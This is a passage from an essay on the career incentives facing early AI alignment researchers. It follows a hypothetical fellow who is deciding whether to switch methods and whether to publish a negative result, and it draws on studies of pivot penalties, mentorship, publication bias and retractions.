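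Hill and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Ten fields showed no penalty, and the three largest of them were small areas of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. They suggest that conference proceedings may be the reason, because proceedings create apparent pivots and also carry some of the most influential new work. The larger computing fields did show the usual penalty, so the study is still relevant to computer science, but this weakness makes its figures a poor guide to changes of technique within machine learning.

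Even a move to another field looks modest on this scale. Researchers' average pivot was about 0.7 when they published in a broad field that was new to them, out of 22 such fields, and about 0.5 otherwise. The corresponding fall in the chance of a hit was about 40 percent. A fellow who left interpretability for AI policy would be making roughly that kind of move, and the study gives her some reason to expect a weaker first paper. For a fellow who replaces one interpretability tool with another, the study supports only the general idea that people do better work on things they know well. How much worse she will do depends on how much of her knowledge carries over, which can hardly be judged from the journals she cites.

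The study's results on patents may be more relevant to fellows who go on to work at AI companies. Hill and colleagues also found a pivot penalty for inventors, in 91.3 percent of the patent classes they could test. But inventors' pivots tended to be either very small or very large, which the team suggests may be because companies assign them to new areas or tell them to continue with old ones. An employee whose company moves her to another method still has to learn it, but she draws a salary while she does, and her colleagues know why her first results are slow. A fellow between programs has to cover her own living costs while she learns, and explain those months to people who don't know her.

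### How much money it takes to redirect a scientist

Citations measure how a paper fares after its author has changed direction, but not how much a researcher would want in return for changing, which might be more or less than the citations suggest. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated that amount from applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research.

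The NIH lets most applicants propose whatever they like, but it also reserves money for particular topics. Each of these targeted programs typically sets aside $2–3 million for a subject such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, as Myers explains in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). A scientist who works on something nearby has to decide whether the money is worth changing direction for, given how many competitors she expects and how much they reduce her chance of winning. Myers modelled these decisions together and estimated how much extra expected funding it took to attract scientists whose work was further from the topic.

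He concluded that getting scientists to move even to "marginally different topics" required substantial funding, and that the costs of switching in science are large. In a working version two years earlier, he estimated that it took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference. That figure comes from the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The abstract of the published article doesn't repeat it, so it is best treated as a rough early estimate.

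A million dollars is probably far too high an estimate of what it would take to turn Ruth into a researcher on probes. The applicants in Myers's study had established lines of medical research, and many would have had staff to retrain, equipment to replace and experiments already under way. A scientist may also turn down a grant because she likes her present topic, so the amount needed to move her depends on her preferences as well as the cost of learning something new. Ruth has a laptop, two papers and some rented computing time. On most of these counts, a fellow should be far cheaper to redirect than the head of a laboratory.

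A fellow has less to fall back on, however. An established scientist who spends a year learning a technique and gets nothing from it has one thin year in a long record, while Ruth might have no income after six months. Whether someone will fund her before she has results matters more to her than the total cost. In the pivot study, Hill and colleagues found that the larger the pivot, the less often authors acknowledged a grant for the work. They consider this natural, since funders usually pay for a specific agenda. It leaves the people who most need money for a transition relying on savings or general support.

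### Staying close to a mentor

A fellow who drops her mentor's method may also move away from her mentor. Two large studies of academic careers have conflicting findings on whether that is good for her.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. They measured success by scientific prizes, election to the US National Academy of Sciences, and a measure combining both with high citations. After controlling for the mentor's record, the protégé's citations and several other factors, they found that protégés who studied different topics from their mentors did better.

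Protégés also did better if they wrote few of their papers with the mentor. Going from writing none of their papers with the mentor to writing all of them together lowered the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.22. Odds of 1 to 20 would fall to about 1 to 90.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to independence. The most talented students may be the ones who are able to leave a mentor's topic, and they would have won more prizes anyway. Prizes also come decades into a career, and few fellows worry about them when applying for their first job.

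In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues looked at the earlier years and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 11,289 American biomedical scientists who had trained with 5,632 advisors between 1985 and 2009 and then started their own laboratories. Over the first ten years of independence, those whose research overlapped more with their advisors' were more likely to win major NIH grants, published more papers and received more citations.

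Ding and colleagues considered several reasons for this. A student who works on the same things as their advisor might benefit from the advisor's reputation, or might have picked up tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. If reputation were the main reason, overlap should help most when the advisor is famous. They found that it helped less as the advisor's status rose, so they favour the tacit knowledge explanation.

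Both results could be right. A young scientist may do best by using what her advisor taught her until she is established, and then moving to topics of her own. One finding from Ma and colleagues fits this kind of delayed benefit. Students of mentors who later won prizes had fewer citations than comparable students for about ten years after graduating (28 a year against 37), and then overtook them. But that comparison is about the mentor's ability, and the students' choice of topic may not have affected the result.

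The advice to stay close and leave later is flawed for a fellow whose method is in trouble, because Ding and colleagues included only people who had obtained faculty positions. Anyone who stayed with an advisor's failing line of research and never got a faculty job would be missing from the data, which would make overlap look safer than it was. Both studies also measured overlap in research topics, and neither was designed to distinguish a student who took her advisor's technique to a new subject from one who used a new technique on her advisor's subject.

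How much tacit knowledge Ruth would lose by leaving depends on how much of what she learned from her mentor applies to other methods. If most of it was about rescuing badly tuned SAEs, she would lose a lot, but staying with a method that nobody wants wouldn't preserve the value of that knowledge for long.

The reference may be harder to replace in alignment than in biomedicine, because the employers MATS interviewed relied so much on endorsements from people they trusted. A mentor can still write truthfully about how Ruth thinks after she has changed method, but he may value people who resemble him. In an earlier study that Ma and colleagues mention, most of the 62 highly productive mentors said their most successful protégés were people whose careers were "essentially identical to their own". This contrasts sharply with Ma and colleagues' own finding about who won prizes. A mentor like this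 could sincerely think Ruth had made a mistake by leaving SAEs, and write her a less enthusiastic letter without meaning to punish her.

### What AI agents could change

AI agents that write code and run experiments could help researchers learn a new method much faster. No study seems to have measured this for researchers who switch methods, so what follows is inference.

Agents should save the most time on routine work. Ruth could give an agent her existing code and ask it to train linear probes on the same activations, add the standard baselines and draw the graphs. She might have results within an afternoon, where she would once have spent a week reading documentation and fixing errors. An agent would help even more with a method further from her own, such as reinforcement learning, which requires more unfamiliar code. She could also try several methods briefly before committing to one,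 which few fellows get the chance to do in their programs.

She would save less time on learning to judge the results. Suppose the agent reports that a probe detects flattery 97 percent of the time. Ruth needs to suspect that the flattering examples all came from one source and share some irrelevant feature, such as length, that the probe is detecting instead. She could ask the agent to look for such problems, but she would still have to decide whether its check was good enough. People have usually learned this judgement by making mistakes slowly and having someone experienced point them out. An agent might help her learn it faster by letting her make more mistakes in a month, but it might also let her produce a polished paper without learning it.

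Credentials and references won't become quicker to get in the same way. Even if Ruth could write a solid paper on probing in three weeks, conference review would still take months. Her mentor would still have watched her work only on SAEs, and a new referee would need time to get to know her. If learning a method now takes two months instead of six, but finding a second referee still takes six, most of the time she needs to switch goes to something agents can't do for her.

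A paper may also become weaker evidence of its author's ability. A recruiter who knows that agents can run standard experiments has less reason to be impressed by a competent probing paper from someone who has just switched to probing. Other people can switch quickly too, so Ruth would face more competition wherever she went. Both effects would make it more valuable to have worked alongside someone who can vouch for her judgement, and she gives that up when she leaves her mentor's area.

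However, her present position would be losing value for the same reason. An agent that can train probes for an SAE researcher can also train SAEs for a probing researcher, so knowing the tricks of either technique would be worth less than it was. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected AI to take over more of the routine experimental work within two years. If they are right, Ruth would give up less by leaving SAEs in 2026 than she would have a few years earlier, even if the move were no easier.

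## Why might a researcher tied to one method hold back a negative result?

A researcher tied to one method may hold back a negative result because publishing it would lower the value of her earlier papers. A negative result is a finding that a method doesn't do what researchers hoped, or does no better than a simpler one. Suppose Ruth trains a linear probe on her flattery data, and it detects 91 percent of the flattery, compared with 90 percent for her SAE detector. A third paper reporting this would show that her second paper had used a complicated tool where a simple one was enough, and it might disappoint the mentor whose reference she needs.

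Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers face a choice about whether to hold back a negative result, or what they decide. The incentives are easiest to see in a calculation with invented numbers.

### The decision as a calculation

Suppose Ruth thinks only of her career, and compares writing up the result with the best other use of her time. She should report it if

$$V(1-d) - fSq - r > A$$

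V is what an ordinary positive paper would add to the researcher's credentials, and d is the fraction of V she loses because the finding is negative. S is the value of her earlier papers, f is the share of that value that depends on the method, and q is the fraction of that share that her report would remove. r is the expected loss through her mentor's reference, and A is the value of spending the time on something else.

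For example, let V = 10, d = 0.3 and A = 5. A negative paper is then worth V(1 − d) = 7 before any damage to the researcher's earlier papers and her reference. Since A = 5, reporting leaves her better off only if that damage is less than 2. For anyone with earlier papers, let q = 0.2.

| Researcher | S | f | Damage to earlier papers (fSq) | r | Value of reporting | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
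| Fellow on her first project | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 7 − 0 − 1 = 6 | Yes |
| Ruth, with two papers on the method | 20 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 − 4 − 1 = 2 | No |
| Senior researcher with a varied record | 60 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 7 − 1.2 − 0 = 5.8 | Yes |

The newcomer has the least security, but she isn't the most reluctant to report because she has no earlier papers to damage. If she had one earlier paper on the method, worth 10, her total would fall to 4 and she would hold the result back. A researcher's exposure may therefore peak after her first papers on a method, not when she enters the field, and fall once she has published on other things. Seniority alone doesn't reduce it. If all 60 units of the senior researcher's record rested on SAEs, reporting would reduce her total by 12, to −5.

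The conclusion depends heavily on the invented numbers. For the senior researcher, reporting comes out ahead of staying silent by only 0.8, so she would stay silent if she too had a reference worth 1 to lose. The discount of 0.3 is a guess, and the real one probably varies with the field and the finding.

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) found a similar pattern, with a different cause, in a model of a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates what he knows, but later he becomes unwilling to change his investments when new information arrives. Ruth could have the same problem, because an employer might ask why she hadn't tried a probe two years earlier.

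### When reporting pays after all

The calculation assumes that Ruth's earlier papers keep their value if she says nothing, but they won't if someone else soon publishes the same finding. If the chance of that is p, her expected loss from staying silent is pfSq, so only the remaining damage, (1 − p)fSq, counts against reporting. With her other numbers unchanged, Ruth should report if p is above 0.75. It may well be that high for her result, because anyone with an AI agent and her dataset could train a linear probe in an afternoon. It would be lower for a failure that took six months of expensive training to discover.

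Being first also earns credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races between teams in structural biology and found that the losers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to publish in top journals. This gives Ruth a reason to hurry, though the losers still received most of the citations that the winners did.

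Ruth may also overestimate the damage to her earlier work. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier papers of scientists with a single retraction to papers with similar citation histories. When someone else had reported the problem, the earlier papers received 6.9 percent fewer citations a year on average. When the scientists had reported it themselves, their earlier papers had no detectable loss. If negative results worked the same way, Ruth's q would be close to zero as long as she published the result herself, so she would get 6 and report.

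The comparison with retractions is loose, though. Ruth's flattery paper contains no error that would justify withdrawing it, and Lu and colleagues note that the self-reported errors may have been more innocent. The retracted papers themselves also eventually lost over 80 percent of their citations, regardless of who reported the problem. Ruth's finding bears directly on her flattery paper, which could lose a lot of value even if her paper on training SAEs lost none.

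The discount d may be smallest for the most damaging results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from existing methods that turn out worse than expected. They think the machine learning community values papers about failures of existing methods more and publishes them more often. Researchers quoted in *Measurement challenges and causes of incomplete results reporting of biomedical animal studies* similarly said that a negative finding can reach a leading journal if it refutes a landmark result. Someone with no SAE papers could publish Ruth's result and get this credit without hurting her own record, as long as she had no mentor in the area to offend.

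A mentor could react well or badly. If Ruth's mentor is pleased that she tested the method properly, r would change from a loss of 1 to a gain of 1. That would raise her total from 2 to 4, which is still too low for her to report the result. An even chance that someone else will publish the finding would, by itself, also raise her total to 4. Both changes together would raise it to 6, and she would report.

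A junior researcher's mentor may have less to fear from a negative result than she does. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) found that eminent co-authors' earlier work lost few citations after a retraction. If negative results are similar, a well-known mentor risks little by welcoming one, unless he has built his whole agenda on the method. But people outside the team may object too. In *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, part of a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, an American physics professor blamed the loss of a grant on a paper showing that a famous group's method was sometimes unreliable.

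### What researchers say holds them back

That survey also asked 1,489 researchers why they hadn't tried to share null results they thought were important. A null result is a negative result in which researchers can't distinguish the estimated effect from zero. Asked about their concerns over publishing in a journal, 69 percent said journals were unlikely to accept such results. A quarter said their co-authors or research group wouldn't want to share them, 20 percent said it took too much time, 16 percent worried about feeling embarrassed or like a failure, and 13 percent feared harm to their careers.

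The answer about co-authors shows that the calculation is incomplete, because the decision may not be Ruth's alone. If her mentor is a co-author, he may be able to stop the paper, or he may never get round to reading the draft.

In other surveys, researchers also cited poor chances of publication and lack of time. According to *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, Franco and colleagues asked social scientists why they hadn't written up null findings, and 15 of the 26 who replied thought such findings had little publication potential. In health research, a systematic review called *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* found that authors had never submitted 85 percent of the unpublished studies to a journal. They most often gave lack of time or low priority as the reason.

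These people seem to have a high d or a high A in the calculation, which is some evidence that protecting earlier papers matters less than Ruth's case suggests. But the Springer Nature question didn't offer that motive as an answer, and a researcher may find it easier to say she was busy than to admit to it.

### Holding back without staying silent

Besides staying silent or publishing a plainly negative paper, Ruth could make a disappointing result look better or avoid finding it. Fellows can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, and a 10-to-12-week program makes it easier.

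The simplest way to hold back a negative result is never to run the decisive comparison. A fellow who trains a linear probe in week two and finds that it outperforms her method still has time to change her project. If she waits until week nine, she has time for little more than rewriting her presentation. She can instead skip the probe, truthfully say that she ran out of time, and leave it to future work. Karl and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers who have to publish regularly also avoid whole projects that seem likely to end in negative results.

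A fellow can also choose a weak baseline. Suppose she spends eight weeks tuning her SAE detector, which catches 90 percent of the flattery, and an afternoon on a probe with default settings, which catches 84 percent. Her method looks like a clear win, although a tuned probe would have caught 91 percent. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting about experiments on information access, includes weak baselines in a list of faults. With a deadline approaching, she will naturally spend her remaining hours on the method the paper is about. Lack of time is a weaker excuse if she could have an AI agent tune the probe overnight.

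Weak baselines can become very common. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles claiming that machine learning beat standard numerical methods at solving equations related to fluid flow. They judged that 60 (79 percent) made unfair comparisons, either because the two methods differed in accuracy or because the standard method chosen was inefficient. When they repeated ten of the results with stronger baselines, the standard methods did better in seven.

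McGreivy and Hakim think many of these researchers meant well and lacked the expertise to choose a strong baseline. But they also blame incentives, because careers in the area depend on the assumption that machine learning will be useful there, and negative results cast doubt on it. That is close to Ruth's position, but McGreivy and Hakim didn't test whether researchers with more at stake chose weaker baselines.

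Changing the metric takes even less time. A fellow in the last week of a program may be unable to train anything new, but she can rescore her saved outputs in minutes. Suppose the probe and the SAE are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning on any one metric. If she tries five unrelated metrics, the chance that the SAE wins on at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 percent. Real metrics overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a reader who sees only the winning metric can't tell how many she tried. A scientist interviewed for *Behind the scenes with genomics researchers* said of negative results, "we just spin the story differently and we still get publications".

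McGreivy and Hakim found signs of similar selection. Some articles reported speed for some equations but not others, and three used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods, 80 percent mentioned speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. Only 8 percent of 60 articles about a technique known to be slower than standard methods did so. Part of this gap arises because the 76 included only articles that compared speed or the amount of computation.

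A fellow can also report her negative result in a blog post or a few slides of her final talk. This suits a short program, since a post takes her a day or two and a paper might take another month. If the people who work on SAEs read it, she has held back very little. But an employer who counts papers won't count it, and other researchers may never find it.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes trying a popular way of solving physics equations with neural networks in 2019, when he was a doctoral student without an advisor. He found that it failed on all but very simple equations, and a friend at another university had also failed to get good results. McGreivy presented his experiments only on a poster at an obscure conference, and he writes that four years passed before anyone published a paper on how the method fails. He was new to the method, so he probably had no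 earlier papers on it to protect. According to the calculation, he should have reported his result, like the fellow on her first project, unless his d or A was higher than the illustration assumes.

A fellow who can turn a failed project into a paper that looks positive could gain the full 10, minus the expected loss from being caught. Honesty is worth 6 to the fellow on her first project, so it is the better choice for her only if that expected loss exceeds 4. For Ruth, it must exceed 8. A newcomer may therefore have no reason to withhold a negative result but still be tempted to disguise it with a weak baseline.

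One senior interpretability researcher has told newcomers that overselling isn't in their own interest, because the experienced people they most need to impress are the least likely to be fooled. He is probably right about employers who read the paper closely, but a recruiter who looks only at titles is easier to impress.

### Leaving a fellowship with nothing published

Fellowships add to the pressure when fellows are expected to produce a paper by the end. Anthropic says the goal of its four-month fellowship is a public output, such as a paper submission, and that over 80 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers.

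In an online argument about that program, one critic objected that two papers from a recent round weren't about AI safety, and advised applicants to make sure they wouldn't end up on such a project. A defender asked whether fellows who had spent months on a project and found something interesting but not directly related to safety should not publish it and have nothing to show for their fellowship. The defender added that any safety findings in the paper would also go unpublished, and that research often ends up far from the original plan.

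The critic replied that applicants should at least know about this beforehand, because otherwise they might unexpectedly have to decide whether to refuse a project. Another participant doubted that newcomers who were looking for work would openly oppose a senior mentor.

They were arguing about relevance to safety, but the defender's reasoning also applies to a fellow whose method failed. She too has spent months learning something that others could use, and an honest paper would give her something to show for it. If she has nothing better to do with the time, A is close to zero, and even Ruth's 2 is enough to make reporting worthwhile. The critic's concern about labelling applies too. A fellow who must have a paper by the end has a reason to present a failed method as promising, and she may not feel able to object if her mentor prefers that version.

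### Career incentive and attachment

The calculation leaves out the months Ruth has already spent on SAEs. If she holds back because she can't bear to see that work come to nothing, she is acting out of attachment to past effort rather than concern for her career. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) give the example of a manager who buys new equipment, soon learns of a cheaper alternative, and refuses to switch because he doesn't want to waste his investment. They explain such behaviour by the manager's concern for his reputation, even though it looks like attachment. Halac and Kremer likewise suggest that a manager may put off quitting a project if recognising failure would hurt his reputation.

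Ruth's private advice to a friend who needs a flattery detector could help separate the motives. A career incentive gives her a reason not to publish the probe's win, but no reason to doubt it, so she should recommend the probe. If she is attached to her SAE work, she may sincerely recommend the SAE. She might have accepted the SAE's score the first time she saw it, but searched the probe's code for bugs three times after it won. The test isn't perfect, because people whose jobs depend on a belief often come to hold it sincerely. But if Ruth had a permanent job and still recommended the SAE, her career would be a poor explanation.

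## How are negative results and admissions of error received?

Reviewers and readers tend to rate a study lower when it reports a negative result, even if the work is just as careful. But scientists who admit that their own finding was wrong seem to lose less respect than they expect, and may gain some. Ruth's third paper would report that a linear probe does as well as her SAE detector, and concede that her second paper should have made the comparison. Nearly all the evidence on how people receive such papers comes from economics, psychology and biomedicine.

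### The null result penalty

It is hard to tell from published papers whether reviewers are biased against null results, because the studies that produce them may also be smaller or worse designed. To avoid this problem in *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists from leading institutions descriptions of four made-up studies each, loosely based on real papers. Each time, they randomly chose whether the description reported a sizeable effect or one close to zero.

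One description was of a trial in Texas that gave 594 of 1,188 school leavers $8,000 each towards college. In one version the money raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, from 17 percent, and in the other by 1.1 points. The two estimates were equally precise, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved the estimate) of 2.9 points in both versions. An effect is usually called statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so only the 6.6-point increase qualifies.

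On average, the economists gave a study with a null result a 14.1-point lower chance of publication in a particular journal. That was a 24.9 percent fall, which implies a drop from about 57 percent to about 43. They also rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower and its importance 0.33 standard deviations lower, and they expected other researchers to be harsher than they were. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students, so experience doesn't seem to reduce it.

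Part of the penalty looks like a mistake. In a second experiment by Chopra and colleagues, 95 PhD students and early-career researchers rated how precisely each study had estimated its effect. They rated the null versions as far less precise, although the actual precision was the same. In the main experiment, the penalty was 3.7 points larger when the description gave a p-value instead of a standard error, though that difference could be due to chance.

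Ruth could try to prevent this mistake by making her comparison very precise. If she tests a detector on 200 flattering replies and it catches 90 percent of them, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. With 20,000 replies it is about 0.2 points, and an AI agent might let her generate and check that many in a few days. Readers would then have little reason to think she just hadn't looked hard enough. But people in the experiment misjudged the precision even when they had the information to get it right, so a bigger test set may help less than it should.

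The experiment has two weaknesses. Only 3.4 percent of the economists whom Chopra and colleagues invited took part, and those who did were guessing what a journal would do, not deciding whether to accept a real paper. Still, even a mistaken belief about reviewers can stop someone from writing a paper. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes an experiment at a psychology conference which suggested that real reviewers also prefer positive results.

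### Null results that experts didn't expect

Chopra and colleagues also added a forecast to some descriptions. In the Texas example, 24 experts had predicted an average effect of either 5.7 or 0.2 points. When the experts had expected a large effect, a null result reduced the chance of publication by 6.3 points more than it did without a forecast. When they had expected almost no effect, the reduction was about the same as without a forecast.

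This matters for a popular method because experts expect a popular method to work. The first careful result against it would be the most useful one to read, and if economists are any guide, it would also be the hardest to publish. The Texas numbers show how much more useful it would be. Suppose a reader starts with the experts' average forecast of 5.7 and treats their disagreement, a standard deviation of 3.2, as her own uncertainty. She then learns of the estimate of 1.1. If she weights each number by one over its squared uncertainty, her new estimate is

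$$\frac{5.7/3.2^2 + 1.1/2.9^2}{1/3.2^2 + 1/2.9^2} \approx 3.2$$

She has lowered her estimate by 2.5 points. If the experts had predicted 0.2, the same calculation would give 0.7, a change of half a point. The unexpected null result changes her estimate about five times as much, yet the economists thought a journal would be less likely to publish it.

The evidence for this extra penalty is weaker than for the main one. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 11 points, and the difference between the two forecasts was not quite large enough to rule out chance. The economists also didn't rate the quality of an unexpected null result any lower, though they seem to have thought journals would penalize it anyway.

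Karl and colleagues believe nearly the opposite about machine learning. In their view, papers on the failure of existing methods do better than papers on new methods that failed. Both views could be true. A reviewer has a reason to care that a method fails if a well-known paper claimed it works, but may suspect the experimenter made a mistake if the result contradicts only a hunch that experts had. Ruth's result contradicts a published claim, but the claim is her own and few people may have heard of it.

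The timing of her paper also matters. When most interpretability researchers expected SAEs to outperform probes, she might have faced the extra penalty for showing that a probe did as well. Now that opinion of SAEs has worsened, many readers would expect the probe to do well, so she would probably face only the ordinary penalty, but she would be telling them something they already believed.

### Papers that nobody writes

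A study can go unpublished because reviewers reject the paper or because nobody writes one. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, could examine both because they had a complete list of studies, including unpublished ones. The list came from TESS, an American program that reviews social scientists' proposals for survey experiments and runs those it accepts. All 221 studies had passed that review, so few of them can have been badly conceived.

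EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a digest for science editors, reports that about half of the studies it covers had been published. The share was 20 percent for studies with null results and about 60 percent for those with strong results. The gap was even wider at the writing stage, where authors were 60 percentage points less likely to write up null results than strong ones.

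By these figures, rejection can explain little of the gap. If authors had written up every strong result, they would have written up 40 percent of the null ones. Half of those null papers would then have been published (20 out of 40), compared with 60 percent of the strong ones. If authors wrote up fewer of their strong results, the difference in publication rates between finished papers would be smaller or would favour null results. So once a null result was written up, its chance of publication was at most about 10 points lower than a strong result's.

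However, that doesn't show that reviewers are unbiased. Authors don't write up results they expect to be rejected, and most of those who explained their decision to Franco and colleagues thought their findings had little publication potential. The null results that authors did write up were probably also the most interesting ones. If reviewers were unbiased and everyone knew it, authors would write up many more null results.

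Authors can also leave a null result unreported and still publish on the topic. A researcher who had been writing up abandoned TESS studies claimed online that some authors had tested a hypothesis through TESS, found no support for it, and then published evidence for it from other samples without mentioning the first test. He didn't say how many had done this.

For Ruth, the biggest losses occur at the step she and her co-authors control. Fellowships make this worse because the funding may end after the experiments are finished but before the writing is.

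### What happens to researchers who share null results

*The state of null results* (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025) gives the full report of the Springer Nature survey, which covers far more people. Its 11,069 respondents came from 166 countries and had all published in a peer-reviewed journal. The survey defined a null result as one that doesn't confirm the desired hypothesis and gave the example of a new method that brings no significant improvement, so Ruth's result would count.

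Eighty-five percent of the respondents said that sharing null results is important. Of those who had obtained null results, 68 percent had shared them or tried to, but only 30 percent had submitted a paper based on them to a journal. The others had mostly told individual colleagues or presented the results at a conference.

Among people who thought sharing was important but had never tried, some feared rejection or resistance from co-authors, about half didn't know which journal to choose, and 35 percent expected few citations. A fellow can find a journal more easily than she can overrule her mentor.

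In the survey, 59 percent of early-career researchers had shared their null results, compared with 75 percent of senior ones. Emery and colleagues point out that senior researchers have had more chances to do so, and sharing once was enough to count. Similar shares of the two groups, 44 percent of early-career researchers and 45 percent of senior ones, thought they were likely to write a paper on a future null result. The survey gives little reason to think that early-career researchers are less willing to report null results.

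Researchers who had published null results mostly described the experience as good. Among 1,228 whose latest null-result paper had been accepted by a journal, 20 percent said it had helped their career and 6 percent said it had hurt. Some had to be persistent. A Danish medical researcher tried a dozen journals over more than two years, and had to make the paper sound less negative before one accepted it. A Canadian biologist found other groups whose similar results had been rejected, and together they published three papers.

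The survey includes the story of an American materials scientist who showed that people were pursuing a line of research on removing sulphur from coal only because of false positive results. Work in the area almost stopped. Many people read his paper, but few cited it, because nobody was writing papers that had reason to cite it. He felt that his reputation as a careful researcher had improved. If Ruth's paper convinced people to stop building SAE detectors, it might likewise look like a failure to anyone who counted her citations.

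These accounts come from people who chose to answer a survey about null results, and this part of the survey covers only those who had published one. Those with the most to lose may have kept quiet, so their bad experiences would be missing. Springer Nature publishes journals that accept null results, so it has an interest in encouraging submissions. The survey's breakdown by subject has no category for computer science, so it provides little evidence about Ruth's field.

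### What colleagues think of someone who admits an error

Scientists seem to overestimate how harshly others will judge them when a finding fails to replicate. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to repeat a result. Some imagined the result was their own, and others imagined it was someone else's. In half the scenarios, the original scientist admitted online that they had probably been wrong, and in the other half they stood by the result.

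The scientists then rated the damage to reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Those who imagined their own result expected an average of 2.87, while those who judged someone else gave 2.24. The gap was widest for suspicion of the scientist's other work, at 2.96 against 2.16. Those who judged someone else also gave lower ratings to scientists who admitted the error (2.09) than to those who didn't (2.38).

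The first comparison may exaggerate how wrong scientists are about how others would judge them. The scientists who imagined their own failure predicted what others would think of them, while the judges said what they themselves would think. Most people probably believe they are fairer than their colleagues, so some of the gap may come from judges flattering themselves. The comparison between admitting and not admitting doesn't have this problem, because all the judges were describing their own reactions.

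Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, tested a case closer to Ruth's, in which a scientist discovers the failure herself. They told 4,786 American adults that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, and asked how able and how ethical X was. They described what happened next and asked again. The changes in ratings below are in standard deviations.

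| What happened next | Change in perceived ability | Change in perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else repeated the result successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to repeat it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to repeat it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without following it up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

X gained about as much credit for ability by publishing her own failure as she would have if someone had confirmed her result, and more for ethics. 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, but were more forgiving of a scientist who moved on.

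But the people in this study knew everything X had done. If Ruth runs the probe, sees that it does better and never mentions it, her reputation will suffer only if a colleague finds out or readers start to wonder why she never made such an obvious comparison.

Respect may not get Ruth a job either. Ebersole and colleagues also asked people to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. The researchers surveyed thought the first was the better and more ethical scientist, and more than twice as many said they should be like the first as said they should be like the second. They also thought the second was more likely to get a job and keep it. In alignment the gap between respect and jobs may be smaller, because references count for so much. A referee who admires Ruth for testing her own method and reporting that it lost can give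 an employer useful information by saying so.

A failed finding can still harm a researcher's reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg did not test a scenario without a failure, so they could show that admission was better than denial, but not how much damage the failure did. In experiments described in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, students and members of the public saw a researcher whose finding had failed to replicate as less competent and less honest, and doubted all of the researcher's other work. Together, these studies probably mean that failure does damage and that admitting it repairs some or all of that damage.

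### What retractions do to careers

Retractions show how people respond when a real colleague's paper fails, which imagined scenarios can't. Lu and colleagues found that an author's earlier papers lost citations after a retraction unless the author had reported the problem. The losses affected papers up to ten years old and grew over time. After five years, they had reached 12.5 percent a year. Only 22 percent of the retractions in the data were self-reported.

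The citation losses add up for an author with many earlier papers. When somebody else reported the problem, each earlier paper lost only about 0.09 citations a year, but authors had an average of 26 earlier papers, so their total loss on those papers was about 2.4 a year. The retracted paper itself lost 2.9. At 0.09 per paper, an author with two earlier papers would lose about one citation every five years. But a fellow who worries about her record is worried about getting her next job, and citation counts are a poor measure of her chances.

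Ruth's case is also much milder than a retraction. Retracted papers lose more than half of their citations, whereas *Self-correction in science* cites research in which a failed replication had a much weaker effect, if any. Her flattery paper would probably keep being cited even after she showed that a probe does as well. That is bad for the literature, but it means she has less to lose by reporting the result.

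A failed method is worse than a retraction in another way, because it affects more than one author. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) reports that retractions didn't reduce citations to other people's papers on related topics and had no apparent effect on a topic's popularity. Readers evidently blame the author for a retracted paper and carry on with the subject. When a method fails, they have reason to doubt every paper that relied on it. Ruth could lose standing because of someone else's result about SAEs, and reporting her own mistakes wouldn't have prevented that.

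Some researchers stop publishing after a retraction. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) followed researchers whose papers journals retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who eventually left publishing, 45.9 percent published their last paper in the year of the retraction or the year before. Authors in the first three years of their careers were much more likely to leave around that time than more experienced authors.

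Many people publish once or twice and then leave research, so some authors who leave after a retraction would have left anyway. To account for this, Memon and colleagues compared 2,743 authors who had a retraction with similar authors who didn't, and found that those with a retraction left earlier. The gap was larger when the retraction had attracted more attention online, though most retractions attracted none.

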